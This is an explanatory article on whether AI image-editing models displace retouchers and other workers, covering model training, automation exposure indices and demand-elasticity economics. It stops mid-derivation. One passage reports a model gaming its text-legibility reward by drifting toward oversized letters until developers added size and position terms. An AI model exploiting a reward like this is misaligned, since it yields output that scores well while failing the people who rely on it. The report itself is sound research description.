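# Will AI that learns from practice displace image editors, designers and skilled manual workers? The evidence so far

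## How image editing is done and how machines learn it

Image editing means altering a picture after someone has taken or drawn it. Photographers, designers and retouchers do it for pay, mostly in Adobe's Photoshop and Lightroom. The work ranges from brightening a portrait to combining several photographs into one advertisement. Software can now do a good part of it from a typed request. An image generator makes a picture from a written description, while an image editing model changes an existing picture as instructed ("take out the hanger"). Both are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers to fit examples. Some recent systems do both jobs with one network.

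Displacement is a fall in paid human work because a machine does it instead, which can show up as fewer jobs, fewer hours or lower pay. Whether software displaces editors doesn't follow directly from which tasks it can do. A task is one piece of work, such as cutting out a background, while an occupation is the bundle of tasks that earns one person a living. When software takes over the cut-outs, what happens to the person who used to make them depends partly on the rest of their work.

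### One coat, from studio to web shop

When a photographer shoots a white fur coat against a white backdrop for an online shop, a retoucher first has to separate the coat from the background by drawing a mask, a layer that marks which pixels to keep. Pixelz, a company that retouches product photographs for web shops, says this takes between 20 seconds and 30 minutes by hand. Hair is slow because every loose strand adds an edge, and white on white leaves little contrast to follow. Pixelz used to send a black leather jacket straight to an automatic background remover, while a coat like this one went to an editor who sketched a rough border, then to a masking model, then to another editor who refined the result. The company says that by 2025 its models also handled low contrast well.

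Then comes clean-up. Samples pick up creases in shipping and storage, and the retoucher irons them out on screen. Pixelz's *The Vocabulary of Post-Production*, a glossary of the trade, also has an entry for filling in fabric that strong studio lights have made see-through. Hangers and fishing line have to go as well. After that the retoucher matches the colour on screen to the colour of the real coat, since a customer who receives a different white may send it back. (The same step can turn one white coat into a navy one and a grey one, which saves a reshoot.)

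The last step on the picture itself is compositing, which merges several shots into one. Clothes shops like to use it for the "ghost mannequin" effect, in which a coat keeps its shape as if worn by an invisible body. Pixelz recommends the effect as a way to show fit without paying for a live model.

The client then reviews the image, and this stage is far from routine. O'Reilly's *The Workflow of a Typical Retouching Job*, a chapter from an older trade book, describes clients marking up a proof and the retoucher making the changes and printing a new one, until the client approves. One client circled every speck of dirt. Another complained that an image was "too sweet" and left the retoucher to work out what that meant. Approval usually comes within a couple of rounds, though one picture went through more than a dozen. The chapter advises retouchers to offer the client ideas and, above all,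 never to become a "mechanical retoucher" who only goes through the motions.

Who edits the photo of the coat depends on who is selling the coat. In advertising it may be the photographer, a retoucher on the agency's staff, a specialist studio, or a pre-press firm, which prepares files for printing. Freelancers sell the same work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. Bulk catalogue work often goes to low-cost outsourcing firms in Asia. Bangladesh is one of the cheaper destinations. The Daily Star's *Creating jobs, bringing home dollars*, an article from about 2022, gives the industry's own estimate of roughly 7,000 people at more than 100 design and image-editing firms there, plus 50,000 freelancers. One employer there estimated that training a competent image editor takes six months, compared with more than two years for a software developer. Official statistics do not always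 count image editors separately. O*NET's *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, groups people who edit negatives and prints with photo-lab technicians and printer operators.

Traditionally, one editor works on an image from start to finish. From 2016, Pixelz replaced this with what it calls a Photoshop assembly line. The company split retouching into more than 35 steps, trained most of its 1,000-plus editors in three to eight of them, and used software to pass each image from one editor to the next, usually through four to six steps. New staff started live work after three weeks instead of two months. Pixelz had also required its editors to use a version of Photoshop that logs every brush stroke, and it holds detailed records for well over ten million images.

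The assembly line made it easier to automate the work one step at a time. Pixelz said in 2025 that it had automated over half of its workflow, that 60% of its machine-made masks needed no further work, and that the other 40% still saved half the usual editing time. If those figures are accurate, automation removes about four-fifths of the human time spent on masks ($0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$). The true figure is probably lower, since the masks that need fixing are presumably the ones that took longest by hand, and a company selling automated retouching has an incentive to overstate the savings. Even so, most of the human work on masks is gone at Pixelz, which still employs editors for other tasks.

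### Removing noise, guided by words

Developers of image generators start with captioned pictures, by the hundred million. Write one picture as a list of numbers $x$. The training program mixes it with random static $\xi$ in some proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\xi$$

The network receives the spoiled picture $x_t$, the value of $t$ and the caption, and predicts $v = \xi - x$, the static minus the original picture. A correct prediction recovers the original, because $x = x_t - t\,v$. For a pixel with value 0.8, static of −0.4 and $t = 0.5$, the network receives 0.2 and should predict −1.2, which gives $0.2 - 0.5 \times (-1.2) = 0.8$. When the prediction is off, the program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the squared error, then moves on to the next batch.

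The caption matters most when $t$ is close to 1, because hardly anything of the picture is left and the words are the best available clue to what it showed. The network therefore learns to associate phrases with how things look. To make a picture from scratch, the program begins with pure static and applies the network's predictions in a series of small steps. To make the picture follow the text more closely, developers usually leave the caption blank during part of training, so that the network can predict with or without it. At generation time, the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them.

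Alibaba's Qwen team describes its full method in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). Its model works on a compressed version of each picture, with height and width each reduced sixteenfold, and takes 40 steps to produce an image, or four in a faster version.

An editing model learns by the same exercise with one more input. Each training item is a triplet: a picture before the edit, the instruction, and the picture after. The network receives the "before" picture and the instruction intact, and has to remove the noise from the "after" picture. Because the exercises are so similar, most editing models are generators with further training, as the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) describes. The Qwen team mixed editing triplets with generation data, at a tenth of the total in the first 700,000 training steps and three-tenths in the next 250,000. The team then trained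 the model for 10,000 steps on a small, hand-curated selection.

### Where the before-and-after pictures come from

Triplets are much scarcer than captioned pictures, so developers manufacture them. *InstructPix2Pix* (2022) established the method. A language model took a caption for the "before" picture and wrote an editing instruction and a caption for the edited version. An image generator then made a picture from each caption, producing more than 450,000 training examples without human retouching. *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes 700 million editing pairs, which a team at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu collected from public datasets, video, the internet and its own pipeline of specialised models and templates. Some pairs can be used twice by swapping the two pictures, so that removing a lamp becomes adding one.

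Human editors' past work supplies a smaller but more realistic share of the training data. *A Benchmark and Baseline for Language-Driven Image Editing* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such dataset, GIER (Grounded Image Editing Request). It began with 38,000 pairs of pictures from Zhopped and a Reddit forum, where amateurs post a photograph with a request and Photoshop experts reply with an edited version. Annotators dropped every pair that asked for a new object or background, or whose edited region the segmentation software of the day could not pick out. That left 6,179 pairs, about one in six.

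The team also hired Photoshop experts through Upwork to label what the forum's editors had done. The experts chose from a list of 23 operations, marked the affected region, and wrote two new requests for each pair. Crowd workers who saw only the two pictures wrote three more. The resulting dataset has about 30,000 triplets, in which the average edit combines 3.2 operations. Editors changed brightness in 51% of the pictures and contrast in 50%, removed an object in 31%, and removed the background in 8%. After that much filtering, this mix is closer to a reflection of what software could attempt in 2020, though Shi and colleagues present it as a fair reflection of what people want done to their photographs. Human raters gave their model, which chained such operations together, 3.20 out of 5, against 3.60 for the forum editors' versions.

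Later projects used the same kind of source. The training data for *InstructDiffusion* (2023) included GIER and over 23,000 more triplets found by searching the web for "photoshop request", and *REALEDIT* (2025) added 48,000 training examples of human edits from Reddit. Models also learn from professional edits. *Learning to Globally Edit Images with Textual Description* (2018), by Wang, Williams and Kang, describes the MIT-Adobe FiveK dataset, for which five professional photographers retouched the pictures. The files include the software commands and settings they used. Most systems that learn from FiveK copy only one of the five, known as expert C, according to *ATune* (2026), so one photographer's taste has shaped a good deal of automatic retouching. Pixelz trains its own models on its staff's edits.

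This material captures little of the back-and-forth with a client. A triplet has one request and one result, so it leaves out the "too sweet" conversation and the eleven proofs between the first and the last.

### Copying and practising

Training on triplets is a form of learning from demonstration, in which the system copies recorded examples of people doing the work. The term fits machine-made triplets less well, because the system is then copying another program. In learning from practice, which researchers call reinforcement learning, the system tries the task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Robots learn their movements in the same two ways.

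A model that learns from practice needs its attempts scored, and for pictures the scores ultimately have to come from human taste. *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026) describes the usual way to collect people's preferences. An annotator looks at a source picture, an instruction and two attempted edits, then picks the better edit or marks them "same". Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts which edit people would prefer and can then score millions of attempts without human review. *EditHF-1M* (2026), one of the largest collections, offers human rankings and scores for over a million edited images. The Qwen team used separate reward models, one for whether the edit carried out the instruction and another for whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. The editing model produces several candidates for each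 request, and training pushes it toward those that score higher than the others.

How much of the learning is practice? The FireRed team published its step counts.

| Stage of FireRed training | Kind of learning | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, mostly on captioned pictures | From examples | 300,000 |
| Continued pre-training, with more editing pairs | From examples | 65,000 |
| Fine-tuning on selected pictures | From examples | 5,000 |
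| Tuning on pairs of a better and a worse edit | From comparisons | 5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts | From practice | 500 |

Practice in the strict sense accounts for 500 of 375,500 steps, or about one in 750. Step counts understate its share somewhat, because a practice step has to generate whole pictures before it can score them. To save the cost of annotators, the team had software rather than people write the instructions and supply the preferences by selecting the better and worse edits.

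A model can also easily raise its score without improving the picture. When the reward for inserting text depended only on whether text-recognition software could read it, the model drifted toward oversized letters that looked wrong in the picture. The FireRed team had to add terms to the reward for the position and size of each character. Legible text is about as clear a goal as image editing offers, and a request like "make it less sweet" would be much harder to turn into a formula.

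Other tools leave the pixels to ordinary software and learn to operate it. These agents, built on language models that also accept images, choose the settings in a program such as Lightroom, and a human can inspect and change each one afterwards. They rely on both copying and practice, whereas today's other image tools learn mainly by copying and use practice for refinement. *ATune* traces these agents back to systems such as Exposure, which used reinforcement learning to pick a sequence of adjustments from a fixed menu. A recent agent, JarvisArt, learned first from examples and then by reinforcement. *RetouchIQ* (2026) trains its agent on the scores of a general-purpose reward model. But according to *ATune*, the language-model agents all need expert edits to start from.

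### Telling a lost job from a displaced one

Hasan (2025), reporting from Dhaka, found that The KOW Company, an image-processing studio, had gone from 650 employees to 550 in a year while its daily capacity rose from 25,000 images to 40,000. Daily capacity per worker therefore rose from about 38 images to about 73. The firm used to advertise 25 openings at a time and now hires around 10 people.

This may well be displacement, but the same chief executive told The Daily Star on another occasion that he reached 40,000 images "with the same human resource". The firm had a little over 500 people in about 2022, so its workforce hasn't shrunk since then. Capacity is also not the same as orders. To settle the matter, we would need to know how many people KOW would employ today if the software had never arrived, which nobody can observe.

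Economists estimate what would have happened without image generators by using a comparison group, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that a freelance marketplace carries 100 design posts a week before image generators appear and 70 a year later. Some of that 30% fall may have happened anyway, because demand may have fallen for all kinds of work. So the researcher looks at posts for work that the generators can't do, and finds that these fell from 100 to 85 over the same year. If design posts would otherwise have fallen at the same rate, there would now be 85 of them. The actual figure of 70 is about 18% lower, and that difference is the estimated effect of the generators.

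The method assumes that both groups would have moved alike without the generators, which no data can confirm directly. Researchers usually check whether the two moved together in the months before, which helps but doesn't guarantee that they would have continued to. The estimate is sensitive to errors in this assumption. If design would have reached 75 anyway, perhaps because online shops were cutting back, the true effect is a fall of only 7% (70/75). If instead AI had taken five posts from the supposedly unaffected group, the right benchmark is 90 and the effect is a fall of 22%.

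What the researcher counts also matters. Lower pay is a form of displacement too, but a study of job posts will miss a retoucher who keeps every client at half the old rate.

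## Forecasts of which occupations machines can learn

Economists began scoring occupations for their risk of automation years before image generators reached the public. Much of that work goes back to a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A retoucher sees at once that a skin tone is off and corrects it, but she couldn't write down the rule she followed. The economist David Autor named this problem Polanyi's paradox. It helps to explain why computers took over payroll arithmetic decades ago but not retouching, since a programmer can only write instructions for steps that somebody can state.

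Learning from examples avoids much of this problem. Nobody at Pixelz has to explain how to find the edge of a fur coat, because a model can learn it from the editors' finished masks. Similarly, a reward model can learn taste from annotators' choices without being given their reasons. The paradox remains where nobody has recorded the skill in use, such as a plumber's sense of how hard to tighten an old fitting. Forecasters today therefore have less reason to ask whether anyone can state the rules of a job, and more reason to ask whether recorded examples exist and whether anyone can score the result.

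### Seventy hand-labelled jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne argued that with enough data machines could do almost any task, unless one of three engineering bottlenecks got in the way. The bottlenecks were perception and manipulation (recognising and handling irregular objects in cluttered places), creative intelligence (producing ideas that are both new and valuable) and social intelligence (negotiating, persuading and caring for people). Their estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation has been widely repeated.

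To turn this into numbers, they read the O*NET job descriptions with a group of machine-learning researchers and labelled 70 occupations. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do every task in it, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then fitted a statistical classifier to these labels using nine O*NET ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, that correspond to the bottlenecks. The classifier uses an occupation's nine ratings to estimate the probability that it is automatable. They ran it on all 702 occupations in their data.

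| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) |
|---|---|
| Photographers | 0.021 |
| Craft artists | 0.035 |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 0.042 |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 |
| Electricians | 0.15 |
| Film and video editors | 0.31 |
| Plumbers | 0.35 |
| Carpenters | 0.72 |
| Stonemasons | 0.89 |
| Cabinetmakers | 0.92 |
| Photographic process workers | 0.99 |

US statisticians count some photo editors in that last group, with the lab technicians. A portrait retoucher in 2013 could therefore be rated almost certain to be automated or almost certain not to be, depending on whether the job was classified as lab work or photography.

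Frey and Osborne checked the classifier by training it on half of the labels and testing it on the rest. It ranked an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled non-automatable about nine times in ten. This is evidence that the labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine ratings, but it doesn't show that the labels were right. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions from Artificial Intelligence* points out that the classifier's results sometimes contradicted the labels. For example, the researchers had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne wanted the model to correct labelling errors, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a problem. But they had labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. If the label for servers was wrong, their confident judgements weren't very reliable,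 and if it was right, the nine ratings miss whatever makes servers hard to replace.

Creative work scored low because, they argued, generating novelty was easy but "stating our creative values sufficiently clearly" for a programmer to encode them was the main obstacle. This is Polanyi's paradox again, although the same paper had just explained how data overcomes it in other kinds of work. They concluded that highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated in the coming decades. Core77's *What's the Likelihood That Your Job Will Be Automated in the Future* quoted the 8.2% score for graphic designers and told its readers they were "still safe for now".

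OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to the public in September 2022, nine years after the forecast. Its developers had trained it on captioned pictures, and nobody had stated any creative values for it. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, trace how generative AI, language models and robotics have since eased the bottlenecks in the 2013 forecast.

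Frey and Osborne gave an occupation a label of 1 only if machines could do every task in it, and graphic designers are still at work in 2026, so the low probability of full automation they gave designers may yet turn out to be correct. But the reasoning behind it, which made designers look safer than electricians, was wrong.

### Scoring tasks, with two worked examples

In *What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017), Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell assessed tasks rather than whole occupations, which allows for the possibility that software might take over only part of a job. After interviewing experts in the field, they listed eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. A task should map well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs, and large sets of recorded examples should exist or be possible to create. Feedback should be clear, and some error should be tolerable. The task should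 not require long chains of common-sense reasoning, a detailed explanation of each decision, or special dexterity, and its nature should not change quickly.

The first four criteria are enough to distinguish a background cut-out from a plumbing repair. The scores below, from 1 to 5, are one reasonable interpretation.

| Criterion | Removing a background | Repairing a leaking pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Clear input and output | 5: photograph in, mask out | 2: the leak may be behind a wall, and the right repair depends on what the plumber finds |
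| Many recorded examples | 5: millions of finished masks | 1: hardly any record of what the hands did and felt |
| Quick feedback | 5: software can compare the mask with an editor's, pixel by pixel | 4: turning the water back on tests the joint, though a slow leak may take months to show |
| Tolerance of error | 4: an editor redoes a bad mask | 2: a bad joint can flood the flat below |
| Average | 4.75 | 2.25 |

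Pipe repair does quite well on feedback, better than a good deal of office work would. Most of the gap comes from the missing records and the untidy starting point, and the first of those could change if someone paid plumbers to wear cameras and instrumented gloves. (The dexterity criterion would pull pipe repair down further, and it is much harder to buy one's way out of.)

The criteria are out of date for creative requests. "A cheerful poster for a bakery" has thousands of acceptable results, so it fails the test of a well-defined output, and in 2017 that was a sensible reason to think it a poor fit for machine learning. Wladawsky-Berger (2018), explaining the criteria, describes systems that depended on large amounts of carefully labelled data, with "cat, not-cat" as the stock example. Image generators have since learned to make posters from pairs of captions and pictures, without needing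 a single right picture for each caption.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell then worked with Daniel Rock to score occupations across the whole economy. According to *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, a set of slides on the project, ten people rated each of 2,059 work activities from O*NET, and the team combined these ratings into scores for 18,112 tasks and 950 occupations. MIT IDE (2018), the university's research group on the digital economy, reported that most occupations had at least some tasks well suited to machine learning, but few had only such tasks. Retouching fits this pattern. A day that is 60% cut-outs at 4.75 and 40% vague client revisions at, say, 2 averages 3.65, which is more than a point from either score.

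### Which abilities do image generators share with people?

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans took another route, through human abilities. Their index starts from ten AI applications, image generation among them, and 52 abilities in O*NET, such as oral comprehension and manual dexterity. Crowd workers judged how closely each application relates to each ability. An occupation's exposure to one application is then a weighted average,

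$$E_k = \frac{\sum_j w_{jk}\,a_j}{\sum_j w_{jk}},$$

where $a_j$ is how closely the application relates to ability $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is how much occupation $k$ relies on that ability. Suppose image generation scores 0.9 for visualising and 0.1 for listening. An occupation that relies on visualising four times as much as on listening gets $(4 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.1)/5 = 0.74$, and one with the weights reversed gets 0.26.

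Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI*, scored occupations separately for exposure to language models and image generators. They concluded that highly educated, highly paid white-collar workers may be the most exposed, which nearly reverses the 2013 forecast. Telemarketers were the most exposed to language models, followed by university teachers of literature and languages. Slides by Seamans (2024) list interior designers as the most exposed to image generators, followed by architects, chemical engineers, art directors, astronomers and mechanical drafters.

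Graphic designers, photographers and illustrators are all missing from those first six places, while chemical engineers are third. This is probably because the method compares people's abilities, not what they sell. Chemical engineers have to picture pipes and vessels in three dimensions, so they share an ability with an image generator, but clients won't replace them with a picture, as they could an illustrator. The image-generation index is therefore a weak guide to how image generators affect people who make images for a living.

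### Scores built around text

The most widely used exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024). People and OpenAI's GPT-4 each judged whether a language model could at least halve the time an O*NET task takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. About 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and writers, analysts and software developers were among the most exposed.

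This scheme suits image work poorly, because tasks that AI can speed up only by handling images form a separate class, which also counts for half. A retouching task that depends on seeing the photograph therefore can't score above 0.5, however good the software gets. The same limit applies to an occupation made up entirely of such tasks, and it is close to the 0.48 that general paediatricians scored.

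Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried to replace judgement with behaviour. In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called "observed exposure", which counts a task only if people actually use Claude for it at work. For each task,

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{at least 100 recorded uses}] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta \geq 0.5] \times \alpha,$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, $\beta$ is the task's score from Eloundou and colleagues, and $\alpha$ runs from 0.5, when people use Claude as a helper, to 1, when it does the task by itself. Averaging over the time workers spend on each task gives the occupation's score. Computer programmers came first with 75%. About 30% of workers scored zero, cooks and motorcycle mechanics among them. Even in computing and mathematical occupations, where the 2024 scores suggest that language models could speed up 94% of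 the work, observed coverage was 33%.

The measure can also miss the automation of image work, for two reasons. Its first condition counts only the use of Claude, so it would leave out the automation at Pixelz, which runs on the company's own models. Its second condition relies on the older scores, so a task that the 2023 judgements put at zero cannot count, however much people use Claude for it. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limit because it bases its scores on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

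### The 2026 indices

Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, address learning from practice directly. They ask how feasible it would be to build a software environment in which a model could practise each of 17,951 tasks. A task that needs a body gets zero straight away, which disposes of 43.9% of them. A language model rates the others from 1 to 10 on eight properties, including how easily one can verify the result, how cheaply software can simulate the setting, and how soon feedback arrives. The average rating $\bar{S}$ then becomes a score out of 100:

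$$RL = \frac{\bar{S}-1}{9} \times 100$$

Data entry keyers have the highest score, 76, which corresponds to an average rating of just under 8. Stonemasons, cement masons and floor sanders score zero. In 2013 Frey and Osborne gave the same three occupations probabilities of computerisation of 0.89, 0.94 and 0.87. The results differ mainly because the studies cover different technologies, rather than because of new evidence about masonry. Frey and Osborne expected robots to take over building work, partly because prefabrication moves it from irregular sites into factories. Tomei and Klein Teeselink deliberately exclude robots, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a stonemason's job is safe from them.

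The new index disagrees with the old ones about creative work. Its correlation with the scores from Eloundou and colleagues is 0.91 over all occupations, but most of that agreement comes from physical jobs that score low on both. When the comparison covers only non-physical tasks, the correlation falls to 0.38, and to −0.10 against the human-judged version of those scores. The remaining disagreement is mostly about knowledge and creative occupations such as musician, curator and writer, where a language model saves time but it is hard to verify that the output is good.

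This matches the trouble the FireRed team had in rewarding legible text without getting oversized letters. But a low score doesn't mean that image editors are safe from displacement, because the index covers only what AI can learn by practice, and image tools became good mostly in other ways. FireRed's model, for example, learned mostly by copying, with only a little practice at the end.

The newest scores date from November 2026. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven language models, supplied with recent news and research, rate 18,796 tasks again, this time against a current system that can browse the web and operate office software. Their most useful finding concerns the credit $\delta$, customarily one half, given to tasks where AI would need image capabilities or extra software. Suppose a designer spends a fifth of her week on tasks that a chatbot speeds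 up unaided, three-fifths on tasks that get this credit, and a fifth on tasks AI can't help with. Her exposure is $0.2 + 0.6\,\delta$, which is 0.2 when $\delta$ is 0, 0.5 when it is one half, and 0.8 when it is 1.

No data can settle the right value of $\delta$, since it expresses how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet. Mouchel and colleagues show that with half credit, their index (after they adjusted it to match observed use of Claude) counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do, and with no credit it counts more. The choice matters especially for image work, because so much of it falls in the class that $\delta$ applies to.

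### What the scores are good for

Forecasts differ even when they follow the same rules. Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a study by Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) in which three leading language models applied the Eloundou rubric to the same tasks. The models agreed on only 57 to 73% of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Results also change between versions of the same model. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), the correlation between older and newer versions was 0.54 for Meta's Llama and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova, compared with 0.68 between two current models from different companies.

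Careful design can reduce this noise. When three models rated occupations using Tomei and Klein Teeselink's rubric, their scores correlated at about 0.97. But the models can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't establish that the scores are accurate. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that scores go out of date quickly as AI improves and that researchers should keep re-estimating them against evidence. Economists were still using the 2023 scores in 2026.

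Earlier forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Anthropic cites a well-known attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth. The US government's occupational projections got the direction of change right but were little better than extending past trends.

Defenders of exposure scores usually say the scores were never meant to predict job losses. Tomei and Klein Teeselink call their index an indication of where pressure may concentrate, "rather than a forecast of net employment". They note that building a practice environment is a fixed cost, which pays off only for tasks that people do at sufficient scale. A Federal Reserve note (2025), which applied the language and image scores to college majors, likewise warned that the data can't show whether AI will replace or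 assist the related occupations.

This defence, that a high score doesn't predict job losses, is right, but it also means that a low score doesn't show an occupation is safe, so 8.2% should never have been read as "still safe for now". Not all forecasters have kept to the modest version, either. Anthropic introduced observed exposure as a measure of "AI displacement risk". It checked that claim against the government's projections through 2034, in which ten more points of coverage go with 0.6 points less job growth. At that rate, programming jobs, with 75% coverage, would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than jobs in an occupation with no coverage. The relationship is slight, and Anthropic had itself found the record of these official projections unimpressive.

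A more modest use of exposure scores is to sort occupations into affected and unaffected groups for a difference-in-differences comparison. A score built around text may put retouchers in the unaffected group, and if they then lose work to image models, the comparison will underestimate AI's effect. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) repeats its analysis with five different measures to avoid relying on one bad score, but this helps only if the five don't all misclassify the same occupations.

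## Why a machine that can do a task may not remove the job

Converting an exposure score into a number of jobs requires a theory of how employers, clients and workers will respond. Many economists start from a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

### Work lost and work regained

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) models production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work (the displacement effect). But the product also gets cheaper to make, and if customers buy more of it, the firm needs more people for the tasks machines still can't do (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have the advantage also bring some work back (the reinstatement effect).

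In the white fur coat example, software that draws the mask displaces the editor who used to draw it. If the catalogue picture now costs less, the web shop may order more angles, and someone still has to match the white on screen to the coat's actual white in each one. Pixelz also needs people to repair the masks its software gets wrong, and developers need annotators to choose between pairs of edits, two tasks that did not exist before the software. But the model measures total demand for labour, which can stay the same even while the editor who drew masks is out of work and somebody else is choosing between edits.

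The new tasks that technology creates for workers don't necessarily make up for the ones it takes over. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects from industry data. They found that employment had grown more slowly over the three decades before their study partly because automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks slowed.

### An image that used to take half an hour

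How many hours the cheaper price brings back depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Say an editor takes 30 minutes to retouch an image and the client pays $10. With AI, the editor spends 6 minutes checking the software's version and the client pays $2. (The editor earns $20 an hour either way.) Each image needs a fifth of the time, and at a fifth of the price clients buy $5^{\varepsilon}$ times as many, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. So

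$$\frac{\text{new hours}}{\text{old hours}} = 0.2 \times 5^{\varepsilon}$$

| Elasticity | Images bought, compared with before | Paid hours, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 0.45 times |
| 1 | 5 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 2.2 times |

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand*, shows that when output per worker rises by 1% and prices fall to match, employment changes by $\varepsilon - 1$ per cent, where $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. He estimates that in the United States the elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

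Bessen's explanation is that people have many uses for cloth and value them differently. When cloth is expensive, they buy one set of clothes. As the price falls, they buy a second set and then curtains. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption rose a hundredfold, so employment grew sharply. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further price cuts hardly increased sales, and gains in productivity reduced employment. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of the decline.

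Demand for pictures could easily follow the same path. A shop with one photograph of each coat has plenty of use for more if they get cheaper, but a shop that already shows every coat in every colour from eight angles probably won't pay for a ninth. An elasticity measured in the first years of cheap images may therefore be a poor guide to elasticity in later years.

The example also assumes that the client gets the whole saving. If the studio cuts its price only to $9, clients with an elasticity of 1.5 buy just 17% more images, and paid hours fall to 23% of the old level instead of more than doubling. The same happens if the software costs so much that it uses up the saving, so technology that saves a lot of labour but little money is among the worst kinds for workers.

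And the example keeps a person in the loop for every image. If checking falls to zero minutes, the hours are zero times the number of images, and no elasticity can rescue them. What's less obvious is how good things can look just before that. Add ten cents of computing to the cost of each AI-edited image, keep the editor's pay at $20 an hour, and hold the elasticity at 1.5:

| Checking time per image | Price | Images bought, compared with before | Paid hours, compared with before |
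|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | $2.10 | 10 times | 2.1 times |
| 36 seconds | $0.30 | 192 times | 3.8 times |
| 6 seconds | $0.13 | 650 times | 2.2 times |
| None | $0.10 | 1,000 times | 0 |

Editors would see their business improve until a check took about half a minute, and then lose all of it. (No real elasticity would stay at 1.5 through a hundredfold fall in price, so the decline would probably start earlier.)

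Bessen thought automation rarely replaced a whole occupation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He expected the same pattern for AI over the next 10 or 20 years because the systems of 2018 failed badly at many of the tasks that make up a job. That reason has weakened considerably since, although his historical count still holds.

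Software can also handle some images entirely while people check the rest. At $2 an image and an elasticity of 1.5, paid hours drop below their old level once more than about 55% of the images go out unchecked. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI can fill the new positions that growing firms create. At an elasticity of 1.5, AI still raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points, and the increase nearly disappears only at elasticities of 4 and above. AI does about a third of the work in either case, but firms use it to fill new positions if they can grow and to replace existing staff if they can't. At 1.5, hiring that never happens accounts for 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs lost, and layoffs account for the rest. The exact threshold depends on the simulation's settings, but an elasticity above 1 helps workers only if people do most of the extra work.

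### When the last task becomes the valuable one

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that the six minutes of checking can be worth more per minute than the thirty minutes they replaced, though so far the two have been counted as the same kind of work. The title refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993 to describe production in which one bad step ruins the whole. If the photo of a coat has a perfect mask but the wrong colour, the coat still comes back to the shop. In such a job, it makes sense to multiply the quality of the tasks rather than add it.

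Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. A worker divides $h$ hours equally among $n$ tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time it gets, $a\,h/n$. If software does $k$ of the tasks at quality $\theta$, the worker can spread all $h$ hours over the others, and output becomes

$$\theta^{k}\left(\frac{a\,h}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

A hypothetical retoucher has four tasks (masks, clean-up, colour and the client's revisions) and does each at quality 1. Her output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. Software then takes over masks and clean-up at quality 0.8. She now has twice the time for colour and revisions and does both at quality 2, which raises her output to $0.8^2 \times 2^2 = 2.56$. If the software's quality were only 0.5, her output would still be 1.

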